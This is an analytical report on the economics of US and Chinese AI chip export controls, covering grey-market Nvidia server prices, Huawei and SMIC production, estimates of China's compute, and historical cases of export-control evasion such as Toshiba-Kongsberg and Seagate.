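Buyers who can't get or afford a B300 have bid up the prices of weaker hardware. The fullest account of the Financial Times' June report, 聯合新聞網's *美管制難擋中企強勁需求 輝達AI晶片黑市價翻倍*, gives these figures:

- A server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to about 600,000. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, puts the top price at $82,000.
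- The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card that startups use to run language models, rose from about 50,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to as much as 130,000.

One trader said that A100s sold almost as soon as they were listed, because companies had no choice but to buy old stock. Tom's Hardware reported that the price of the RTX 6000D, a weaker card Nvidia designed for China, had doubled by early November.

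GPU rents in China rose too. In June 2026, the Financial Times found that they were about the same as in the United States, or in some cases higher for Blackwell chips. Two years earlier, GPUs had generally been cheaper to rent in China. In April 2026, a B300 server there cost up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, which is about $27,000, or $4.65 per chip per hour. The US rate had been $4.55 the previous November.

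At that rent, an owner who paid 7 million yuan would need about three years to earn it back. An owner who paid 22 million would have to charge more than 600,000 yuan a month to earn it back in the same time. Freedom Bunker finds that $3 million would rent eight B300s in the United States for about six years.

These are poor terms for a chip that newer models may overtake within two or three years. Buyers may accept them because they expect Chinese rents to rise much further, or because they need to keep sensitive data on their own machines. But perhaps few servers sell at 22 million yuan. One reseller said customers were increasingly leasing instead of buying, and that this had pushed up B300 rents in China by nearly 10 percent since mid-November.

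### Memory costs, AI demand or enforcement?

Memory is one of several reasons traders give for the rise in server prices. It became more expensive throughout 2026, and a B300 server contains about 2,300 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. One seller told the Financial Times that memory prices had raised costs further and made it harder to expand into other business.

But higher memory costs would also raise the price of the same server in the United States. Between late 2025 and April 2026, the US price rose by about $50,000 and the Chinese price by about $430,000, so memory and all other worldwide costs together account for around an eighth of the Chinese increase. Their share is less certain after April because US price estimates vary widely. If the US price rose from $550,000 to $1.2 million by late November, worldwide causes could account for up to a third of the $2 million increase in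 China. The A100 servers are further evidence against memory as the main cause. Their makers bought the memory years ago, so current memory prices can affect the price of these servers only by making newer ones more expensive.

Demand for AI services is a stronger explanation. Morgan Stanley found, according to The Standard, that usage of models from MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba in February and March 2026 was up to six or seven times its December level. The companies needed more chips to serve those users just as server prices were rising.

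But demand also rose outside China. The hourly rent of a B300 in the United States rose about 70 percent between November 2025 and October 2026, while the price of a B300 server in China rose almost fivefold. Rents and purchase prices need not move together, but the difference is large. Demand may have grown faster in China, and a given increase in demand also raised prices more there, because Chinese buyers could not simply order more chips from Nvidia. In the example with 30 chips, if buyers wanted 25 more at every price and no more arrived, the price would rise from 145 to 170.

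Enforcement best fits the timing of the price increases. The four industry sources in the April report said prices had been climbing since early in the year but rose sharply after the grey market came under pressure, and they pointed to the Super Micro prosecution in March. In June, traders told the Financial Times that US investigations had disrupted their supply since late 2025 and that middlemen were running greater risks. Nvidia's cuts to its list of authorized Asian buyers probably reduced supply further.

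Chinese authorities did some of the enforcement. The H200 had been relatively easy to buy on the grey market, but by June traders said that customs officers had orders not to let it in. The authorities had also banned imports of a gaming chip that Nvidia made for China. Traders could still buy H200s in Hong Kong and hide them in servers that customs allowed, but one said that nobody dared to do this on a large scale because the Chinese government was harder to defy than the American one. Part of the scarcity premium therefore comes from Beijing's policy of favoring Chinese chips, not from US export controls.

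The US limit on renting chips abroad came too late to explain most of the rise. A B300 server already cost $2.8 million in October, before BIS announced the limit on November 16, although some buyers may have expected it. In the weeks after the announcement, the price stayed at around 22 million yuan. The limit's effect on prices could still grow as companies lose their rented capacity. One trader, who has an interest in predicting a shortage, told the New York Post that the current supply might run out in two or three months.

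The increase can't be divided precisely among these causes. Memory accounts for the smallest share. Growing demand and tighter enforcement by both governments account for most of the rest, and they reinforced each other, because the same chip shortage hurt Chinese companies more as they gained users.

### What buyers outside China pay

Buyers in the United States and most other countries have probably paid less because of the controls, since the chips that Chinese companies can't buy are available to others. The 3.4 million chips that companies applied to ship to China by May 2026 would provide about a sixth as much computing power as all the chips sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, though some of the requests were surely inflated or overlapping. If Chinese customers had been free to bid for chips, other buyers would have paid more or waited longer. Since Nvidia tends to leave prices unchanged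 on existing orders, the main benefit may have been a shorter wait.

Prices outside China still rose in 2026 because demand grew faster than supply. In late November, renting a B300 in the United States cost 58 percent more than a year earlier. The increase would probably have been larger without the controls.

The effect became easier to see after the November rule, when operators in Southeast Asia started looking for buyers to replace their Chinese tenants. Goldman Sachs estimated that Chinese AI work made up 15 to 25 percent of the region's data center demand, according to Freedom Bunker. Some reported price cuts were much larger than the 7 percent fall in the rental index. SpaceX cut its short-term rates for small clusters of B200s and B300s from at least $15 per chip per hour to between $10 and $12, and some multi-year rents fell by 30 to 40 percent within weeks.

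These cuts seemed to be concentrated in Southeast Asia and in resale, according to a Goldman Sachs specialist, who noted that the rental indices on Bloomberg had not fallen. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year. If Kress is right that waiting customers will make up for any lost sales, those customers will soon buy the extra chips too, and the discounts won't last.

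Some buyers outside China may pay more, because smugglers compete with them for servers. A trader who expects to sell a server for $3 million in Shenzhen can afford to pay far more for it in Kuala Lumpur than a local company. The price gap is at least $225,000 per chip, so an operator with 1,000 idle B300s could in principle make $225 million more by selling them into China than by selling them lawfully, before smuggling costs.

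## Chinese-made chips and how much of the gap they fill

Chinese companies that can't import Nvidia chips, smuggle them or rent them abroad can buy AI chips made in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend chips account for about 80 percent of the computing power China produces. Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half as many as Nvidia's H100.

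### SMIC's wafers and yield

SMIC makes the processor dies for the Ascend 950. It has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has to use older ones that can't print the finest lines in a single exposure. Instead, it prints the pattern in several passes, lining up each pass with the one before. This is slow, and every pass can introduce flaws. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

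Flaws are most costly on large dies. If they fall at random, with an average of D per unit of area, the share of dies that have none is

yield = e^(−D × die area)

Huawei probably shrank the dies in its AI chips to get more working silicon from each wafer. The Ascend 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, has two dies of about 665 mm², while the Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work. With the same density of defects, only about 18 percent of 665 mm² dies would work, compared with 35 percent of 400 mm² dies, so the smaller dies would have doubled the working silicon from each wafer.

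SMIC keeps its yield secret. CNAS estimated in September 2026 that 26 percent of SMIC's 7-nanometer dies worked, compared with 90 percent at TSMC (Heffernan, *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*).

Even if only 26 percent of dies work, SMIC can process enough wafers for the chips that Huawei is making. A wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 mm², so about 37 would work, enough for 18 processors with two dies each. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which would take roughly 5,000 wafers a month. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC's advanced lines could process 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026.

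But Huawei's phone processors and other companies' AI chips also need those lines. Patel and colleagues noted that phone makers such as Xiaomi ordered their own processors from TSMC, which left more of SMIC's capacity for AI chips. The November 2026 foundry rule could change that. TSMC and Samsung have paused some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk. If these three customers turn to SMIC, wafers could become scarce as well.

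### The shortage of memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tighter limit for now. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has started producing HBM3, which South Korean companies began shipping in 2022. Only a fifth of CXMT's output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, will supply enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 Ascend chips.

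Huawei designed the Ascend 950 around this shortage and sells two versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950DT has HBM and reads data from memory at 4 terabytes per second, somewhat faster than an H100. The 950PR reads only 1.6 terabytes per second, because it probably uses memory similar to that in phones, which CXMT can make in volume. The 950PR can still process prompts well, since that mostly takes arithmetic, but it generates text much more slowly than the 950DT.

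Huawei's use of slower memory upset at least one forecast. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and that Chinese HBM would be enough for only about 300,000. Their estimate for Chinese HBM was close, but they had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, and half of the Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026 use it.

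### How many Ascends Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. It arrives at the 2026 figure by adding up the memory from each source:

| Chip | Source of its memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
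| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

The last column is the number of chips multiplied by their 8-bit performance relative to an H100 (16-bit for the 910C). Epoch AI's own total is 880,000. More than 40 percent of that depends on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of that memory this year. The amount of smuggled HBM is a guess based on unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

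Other estimates are much lower. The Institute for Progress expected Huawei to make between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, according to the Hudson Institute. At 2.5 H100s per B300, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. The Washington Examiner reported that a Commerce Department official put Huawei's 2025 capacity at only 200,000 advanced AI chips.

Later evidence favors the higher figures. In September 2026, Huawei said that customers had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C "super-nodes", according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). At 384 chips each, they would contain at least 384,000 910Cs. Huawei also expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports. The 2025 revenue is about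 $9,300 per chip, and at that price $12 billion would pay for 1.3 million chips. Both checks rely on Huawei's figures, but if the company had made only 200,000 chips in 2025, it would have had to sell them for $37,500 each, which is very unlikely.

### Selling before the deadline

Much of Huawei's production depends on HBM that Samsung shipped to China in the weeks before US limits took effect. BIS announced the limits on December 2, 2024, and gave companies until December 31 to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, more than half of the 13 million that China obtained in total. Samsung had plenty available because it had struggled to sell HBM to Western makers of AI chips.

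A 910C uses eight HBM stacks, so seven million stacks would be enough for 875,000 chips, or about 665,000 H100-equivalents, before packaging losses. This is about as much computing power as Epoch AI's central estimate for all the AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and the HBM shipments were legal.

Toolmakers often had longer to sell to China before controls applied. Patel and colleagues explain that the US government usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its equipment rules and expects their governments to adopt similar ones, which can take six months or never happen. Meanwhile, Chinese factories order years' worth of machines. American toolmakers lose these sales, and Chinese buyers bear part of the control's cost because Japanese suppliers charge extra for fast delivery. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024,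 making it the world's fourth-largest customer. CXMT stockpiled tools because it expected BIS to add it to the Entity List, but BIS didn't.

The rules still allow some sales of chipmaking tools to China. ASML can ship one of its older lithography machines to certain SMIC plants, and that machine can make 7-nanometer chips, though slowly and with a low yield. Most tools for bonding one die on top of another are also uncontrolled. Huawei plans to stack the logic in its Ascend chips this way from 2030 to make up for SMIC's larger transistors. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of these bonding machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter.

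According to BIS, Applied Materials sent ion implanters, which alter the electrical properties of silicon, to its South Korean subsidiary in 2021 and 2022. The subsidiary then shipped them without a license to SMIC, which was already on the Entity List. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the shipments and the most the law allows.

Applied Materials would have made about $60 million on the machines at a gross margin of a little under half, so the penalty was roughly four times its profit. Seagate's fine was only 27 percent of its sales to Huawei. A toolmaker that expected to pay the maximum penalty would have good reason to check its subsidiaries' shipments. But Applied Materials' penalty came more than three years after the last shipment, and SMIC had the machines throughout.

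### Beijing's own restrictions

Chinese authorities added their own limits on chip imports to the US export controls. GuruFocus' *China's AI Gambit* reports that in 2025 they advised companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 and RTX Pro 6000D. According to Heffernan, two people told Reuters that regulators had ordered new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. In 2026 the authorities held up most H200s at the border, which is why so many are in Hong Kong.

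These restrictions steer buyers toward Huawei. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have placed large orders for its 950PR chip, and the chip's price has reportedly risen by about 20 percent. Tom's Hardware also attributes the shift to DeepSeek, which adapted its V4 model to Huawei's Ascend chips before releasing it in April 2026.

Because the US and China restrict the same chips, it is hard to say what the US controls achieve alone. If both governments bar a chip, lifting one ban has no effect, and an observer could wrongly conclude that the ban had never mattered. This is roughly what happened with the H200, whose deliveries hardly rose after the US government began to license it. But the cause is disputed, and Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году* attributes the low deliveries to both customs disputes and Washington's demands for control over how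 buyers use the chips.

The US ban on the B300 clearly has an effect, since Chinese buyers pay several times the American price for one. But nobody knows how many B300s Beijing would let in if the ban ended. And if US controls led Beijing to favor Chinese chips, those controls are indirectly responsible for some of the H200s being in Hong Kong.

### Adding up China's computing power

No official figure exists for China's total, but the estimates for each source can be put together in millions of H100-equivalents:

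| Source | End of 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 0.9 (0.4–1.4) | 2.0 (0.6–4.2) |
| Smuggled chips | 0.7 (0.3–1.6) | 1.0 (0.5–2.2) |
| Legal imports | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Chips rented abroad | 0.5 (0.3–0.7) | 1.1 (0.7–1.2) |
| Total | 2.5 | 4.6 |

The estimate for Chinese-made chips uses Patel and colleagues' figures of 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. A 910C equals about 0.76 of an H100 and the older 910B about 0.32, so the two years' chips together equal roughly 710,000 H100s. Adding 25% for other Chinese designers gives 0.9 million H100-equivalents. Including Epoch AI's forecast for 2026, also increased by 25%, raises the total to 2.0 million.

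The low figures use the Commerce Department's estimate for 2025 and the Institute for Progress's lowest estimate for 2026. The high figures use the upper end of Epoch AI's range for 2026 and assume that Huawei makes only half of China's AI computing power. That assumption is based on estimates from two financial firms, both cited by Hindustan Times. Everbright Securities estimated that Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese market in 2025, and UBS estimated that all Chinese designers together had two fifths.

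The 2025 smuggling figure and its 90 percent interval come from Epoch AI. The addition for 2026 comes from trade records. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that goes through Malaysia therefore appears only in China's figures for trade with Taiwan, which show 75 times as much server value as Taiwan's do. Ordinary servers account for some of the difference, but shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, about the price of an AI server.

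Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion worth in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that is 220,000 chips, or between 220,000 and 550,000 H100-equivalents depending on how many are Blackwells. They also say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 in a server draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would correspond to about 1.1 million H100s, or nearly 2 million H100-equivalents if most were the more efficient Blackwells. Both of these power-based estimates are above the central estimate of 1.0 million but within its range.

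The figure for legal imports is Epoch AI's total for China minus smuggled and Chinese-made chips, so it has no uncertainty interval of its own. Nvidia's licensed H200 sales add at most 120,000 in 2026. If Beijing allowed the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong into the mainland, legal imports would more than double.

The rental figures for late 2026 come from the Institute for Progress and ChinaTalk, and the minimum is based on reported deals. Subtracting the 700,000 H100-equivalents added in Johor and Batam during 2026 from these figures gives a rough estimate for the end of 2025. The ranges leave out King's theoretical ceiling of 9 million.

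The total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents matches the Institute for Progress's, but this is weaker support than it seems because the table uses the institute's estimate of rented chips. The institute's total is also hard to reconcile with its lower estimate of Huawei's production, since subtracting smuggled and rented chips leaves more than 2.5 million H100-equivalents for legal imports and Chinese chips. The institute may have raised its estimate of Huawei's output after June.

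Chinese-made chips thus supply a little over 40 percent of what Chinese companies can use. The gap can also be measured by what companies wanted to import. Chinese designers will produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in all of 2026, about a third of the 3.4 million chips that exporters had applied to ship to China by May. The share would be somewhat higher if inflated applications were excluded.

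### The comparison with the United States

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, five times the computing power China has accumulated from all sources. It estimates Huawei's output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent. Another Epoch AI study, reported in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, estimates that the United States received 72 percent of the AI computing power supplied worldwide between 2022 and June 2026, while China received 18 percent of the chips but less than 10 percent of the computing power.

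Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows the difference at a single site. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on its roofs. They used these measurements to work out how much heat the buildings can release, and so how much power the servers can draw. Four buildings have enough cooling for AI, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Moving fans and condensed vapor suggest that three of the four are running.

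Cottier and Bye estimate that the three buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s (90 percent interval 36,000 to 141,000). This makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centers in China, but it has about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or an eighth at the top of the interval. The images can't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred the mix from Huawei's sales. If the buildings held smuggled Blackwells instead, they could have far more computing power.

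Chip supply, rather than electricity, limits the site. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work as Chinese chips for the same power, so a data center using Chinese chips needs about 2.5 times the electricity to do the same work. China can supply that electricity more easily than it can supply the chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will double its power use by early 2028 but reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents.

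Chinese companies have had access to bigger clusters abroad. If the three large Johor sites received most of the 700,000 H100-equivalents added in the region in 2026, they gained an average of over 200,000 each, more than twice Horinger's total.

### Did the controls create Huawei's market?

Critics argue that the controls gave Huawei a market it could not have won by itself. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* says that protection from foreign competition let Huawei expand its research and production, and that Huawei executives openly acknowledge that US policy helped. Huawei's share of the Chinese market roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025. UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028.

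Supporters of the controls reply that China was going to build its own chip industry anyway and is still far from meeting its needs. The Chinese government set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the AI chip controls. AI Central notes that China launched the third, worth $47.5 billion, in May 2024, long before the US loosened its rules on the H200. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

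Both sides can be partly right, because limits on selling finished chips remove Huawei's strongest competitor, while limits on selling tools and memory restrict how many chips Huawei can make and how good they are. A government could allow Nvidia to sell chips to China while still withholding HBM and lithography machines, so evidence that memory controls hold Huawei back doesn't show that banning the H200 was wise. A rise in Huawei's market share doesn't show that China has enough chips either, since that share would also rise if Beijing kept Nvidia's chips out.

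Data on Huawei's orders would help settle the argument. As long as Huawei sells every chip it can make, barring Nvidia's chips raises Huawei's prices and gives it more money to invest, but doesn't increase its output that year. The rise in the 950PR's price suggests that Huawei was selling all it could make in 2026. The critics would have a much stronger case if Huawei had unsold chips while Nvidia's were available and sold them once Nvidia left.

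Another useful test would be what Chinese companies buy when both governments let them choose freely. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argued that they would keep preferring Western chips for training for at least several years, mainly because of better software. The reported orders for 2 million H200s support this, as does DeepSeek's failure to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascends even with Huawei engineers on site. An analysis cited by ChinaTalk also found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese companies. However, the Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines.

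If Beijing released the H200s in Hong Kong, a drop in Huawei's orders would suggest that the ban on Nvidia chips had protected Huawei. If orders didn't fall, Chinese companies might want a domestic supplier regardless of what they can import, or they might need every chip they can get. The comparison would have to exclude state-funded data centers, because they can't choose Nvidia.

It should be clearer by 2028 whether the tool and memory controls work. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make just under 1 million H100-equivalents that year if it used only Chinese HBM. An output of several million without large-scale smuggling would mean that the controls had failed to hold back Chinese memory makers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) projects that the United States would have 12 times as much computing power as Chinese companies in 2027 if the US government strictly enforced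 its limits on smuggling and renting and stopped licensing the H200. By 2030, that lead would grow to 17 times if Chinese chip production expanded slowly, but shrink to five times if it expanded fast.

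## Evasion of earlier export controls

Governments restricted advanced computers, machine tools and chips long before they restricted AI accelerators, and buyers evaded those controls too. These earlier cases show how goods got through, what consequences suppliers faced and how much buyers gained.

### Western computers and chipmaking tools in the Soviet bloc

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful goods from communist countries. CoCom kept common lists of weapons, nuclear goods and "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military uses. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes it as an informal agreement with about a dozen staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. Selling a listed item generally required every member's consent, but each government enforced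 the lists itself and faced no penalty for ignoring them.

In 1976, the American machine tool maker Cyril Bath lost a Soviet order for ten metal-forming presses. The US government had eventually agreed to the sale because a French company already sold similar ones. But the French had never asked CoCom for permission and did not admit to the sales, so CoCom refused the American request. Computers caused similar disputes. According to Cain's *Computers and the Cold War*, the United States let Britain sell its slower computers to the East, while strictly controlling faster ones, to keep Britain involved in CoCom.

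The Soviet Union obtained much of the rest illegally. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes two programs. In one, a military commission sought documents and single samples for Soviet engineers to copy. In the other, trade officials and intelligence officers bought large quantities of equipment for production lines. Soviet factories acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment from the early 1970s to the early 1980s, some of which was not subject to export controls.

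The United States identified over 300 firms in more than 30 countries that took part in diversions. Independent traders did most of the work, setting up front companies, arranging shipping and sometimes installing and servicing the equipment. Richard Mueller, a West German, at one time had more than 75 firms in six countries. In late 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven large VAX computers, made by Digital Equipment Corporation, which his front companies in South Africa and West Germany had bought in the United States. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment.

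Many of the front companies were Austrian and bought lawfully from makers such as IBM and Siemens, according to The Insider. Shipping the goods onward could also be lawful. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported that $11 million worth of computers and related equipment had legally gone through Austria to East Germany, and probably on to the Soviet Union.

Western manufacturers rarely knew about the diversions and usually got their normal price. The Soviet buyers bore the extra cost of the traders' fees. A supplier that sold directly could also go unpunished for a long time. Inventing Europe's *Circumventing restrictions* describes a California company that exported more than $800,000 worth of data processing equipment to Poland and other restricted countries in 1974. The authorities took legal action only after counting 55 violations.

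### What copying did for Soviet industry

Soviet engineers saved several hundred person-years of development by copying an American tester for memory chips. They also saved work by copying the design of IBM's 360 and 370 series for their Ryad computers, which let them use software written for IBM machines.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that the West's lead over the Soviet Union in microelectronics had shrunk from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years in 1985, largely because of the equipment the Soviets had acquired. If so, Soviet industry had made about 16 years' worth of Western progress in 10 years. But the Pentagon was arguing for tighter controls and had reason to stress the damage, while the estimates of time and money saved came from Soviet ministries that had an interest in making the program look useful.

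Copying also kept the Soviet Union behind, because engineers can't copy a machine until someone else has built it. IBM announced the 360 in 1964 and its successor, the 370, in 1970, before the first Ryads were in regular production. The Pentagon concluded that the Soviet Union had to follow the West's technical direction and would fall further behind without new Western technology.

It is hard to say how much of the remaining gap CoCom caused. The Pentagon itself blamed the Soviet Union's dependence on Western technology on weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy and secrecy. Cappiello's *Minding the Gap* (2010) argues that shifts in Western controls during the 1960s changed Soviet technology policy, so the controls probably influenced what the Soviet Union chose to build, buy or copy.

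### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

The best-known violation of CoCom's rules involved machines for making submarine propellers. A spy ring led by the American John Walker had told the Soviet Union that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. Smoother propellers are quieter, but cutting them requires a milling machine that can move along many axes at once. CoCom barred its members from selling the Soviet Union machines with three or more axes.

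In 1981, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four machines, each with nine axes, for $17.4 million. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), each machine was two stories high and weighed more than 220 tonnes. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computers that controlled them. A small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow had brought the parties together, and C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, handled the export.

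The companies evaded the export controls by lying on the license applications. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Nobody at the ministry questioned the application or noticed that a different machine had left the country. The contract included five years of service and spare parts, and engineers from Japan and Norway made six trips to the Soviet Union to install the machines. Toshiba Machine later sold four more propeller machines, all five-axis models, for $10.7 million.

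Accounts of the discovery differ. Japanese officials said that an employee of the small trading firm had threatened to reveal the sale unless someone paid him, and that he then wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Pentagon officials said they had deduced the sale from a series of clues. The public learned of it in April 1987.

The Japanese government banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. The ban was estimated to cost the company more than $100 million in sales, over three times the value of the eight machines, though the lost profit would have been much smaller. Police arrested two employees, and the chairman and the president of the parent company, Toshiba, resigned. The Christian Science Monitor reported that an investigation commissioned by Toshiba found that Toshiba Machine's top management had approved the sales. The Norwegian government closed Kongsberg's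 trading company and charged its manager with giving false information.

Members of the US Congress wanted to punish the parent companies as well, while the Reagan administration preferred to work with Japan and Norway on better controls. CIA's *The Toshiba Case* recounts that in August 1987 the agency told officials about strong but inconclusive evidence that Toshiba itself had been involved in transfers of chip technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and barred the US government from buying from their parent companies.

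Estimates of the military damage ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. One Pentagon official told reporters that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would need to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to make up for it. Japanese officials disputed the American view. Soviet submarines were becoming quieter, but Wrubel notes that Soviet engineers had also made their own advances. Only two of the nine-axis machines were in place by the end of 1983, so the machines can't explain improvements in submarines that Soviet shipyards had already finished.

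Even the lowest estimate of the damage is more than 35 times what Toshiba Machine received. So a fine based on the value of a sale, like the maximum fine under US export rules today, may be far smaller than the damage the sale causes.

Both governments tightened their rules. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five and planned to increase its licensing inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway, which had only six export licensing officials compared with 488 in the US Commerce Department, proposed hiring more and extending the time limit for prosecuting violations from two years to ten. The old limit had left little time to prosecute because a sale could go undiscovered for two years or more.

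### Huawei's suppliers after 2019

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. Many chips made abroad contained too little American content to be subject to US export rules, so the listing did not cover them. Some American chipmakers resumed sales from foreign factories within weeks, and TSMC continued to make Huawei's own processors.

In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foundries made to Huawei's designs, but it let the foundries deliver chips already in production until mid-September. In August it extended the rule again to cover other companies' products. Huawei used the grace period to stockpile. It had already increased its purchases in 2019, when it reported spending 167 billion yuan (about $23 billion) on chips, components and materials, 73 percent more than the year before. Chinese companies similarly stockpiled Samsung's high-bandwidth memory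 in December 2024.

Suppliers could also keep selling lawfully under BIS licenses. Reuters reported that BIS approved 113 licenses for sales to Huawei worth $61 billion between November 2020 and April 2021. As with the H200, this is the value of permitted sales, and actual sales may have been much lower. Intel and Qualcomm sold laptop and phone chips to Huawei under license until BIS revoked some of the licenses in May 2024.

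The controls still seriously hurt Huawei. Its revenue fell 29 percent in 2021, partly because it could not get enough advanced chips for its phones and partly because it had sold its Honor phone brand. The stockpile and licenses reduced the harm and gave Huawei time to find Chinese suppliers.

Seagate was unusual in violating the controls openly. After the August 2020 rule, the world's only other makers of hard disk drives, Western Digital and Toshiba, stopped supplying Huawei, but Seagate announced that it would continue. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023), Seagate shipped about 7.4 million drives, worth $1.1 billion, over the next 13 months. It also gave Huawei more than $1 billion in trade credit, and an agreement with Huawei gave it priority over Huawei's other suppliers.

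Seagate later said it had believed the sales were lawful. The rule depended on whether a factory used certain equipment based on American technology, so the company could argue that its drives were not covered. Seagate admitted the conduct in its settlement with BIS in April 2023, about a year and a half after the last shipment.

BIS estimated that the $300 million penalty was more than twice Seagate's net profit on the drives, which implies a profit of at most about 14 percent of sales. Seagate therefore lost money on the violation, but a foundry with TSMC's margins might not have. Seagate also had to accept several years of audits, and BIS can ban it from exporting if it breaks the rules again.

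When two of three suppliers obey a rule, the third can take the business they give up. Seagate gained a large customer that had no other supplier, so its competitors' compliance made violating the rule more profitable.

### Western chips in Russia after 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and other allies banned exports of many electronic goods to Russia. They later drew up a common list of 50 product types that Russia needs for its weapons, from processors to bearings and machine tools.

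Many of the chips are ordinary commercial parts that distributors sell in huge numbers, which makes them hard to control. In 2022, Russia imported $749 million of American semiconductors after the invasion, 2.8 times as much as before it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Russia bypasses China to import $1 trillion worth of US semiconductors*. The $1 trillion in the headline is too high by a factor of more than 1,000. About three quarters of the chips came through Hong Kong and mainland China, and smaller shares came through countries such as Turkey and the Maldives.

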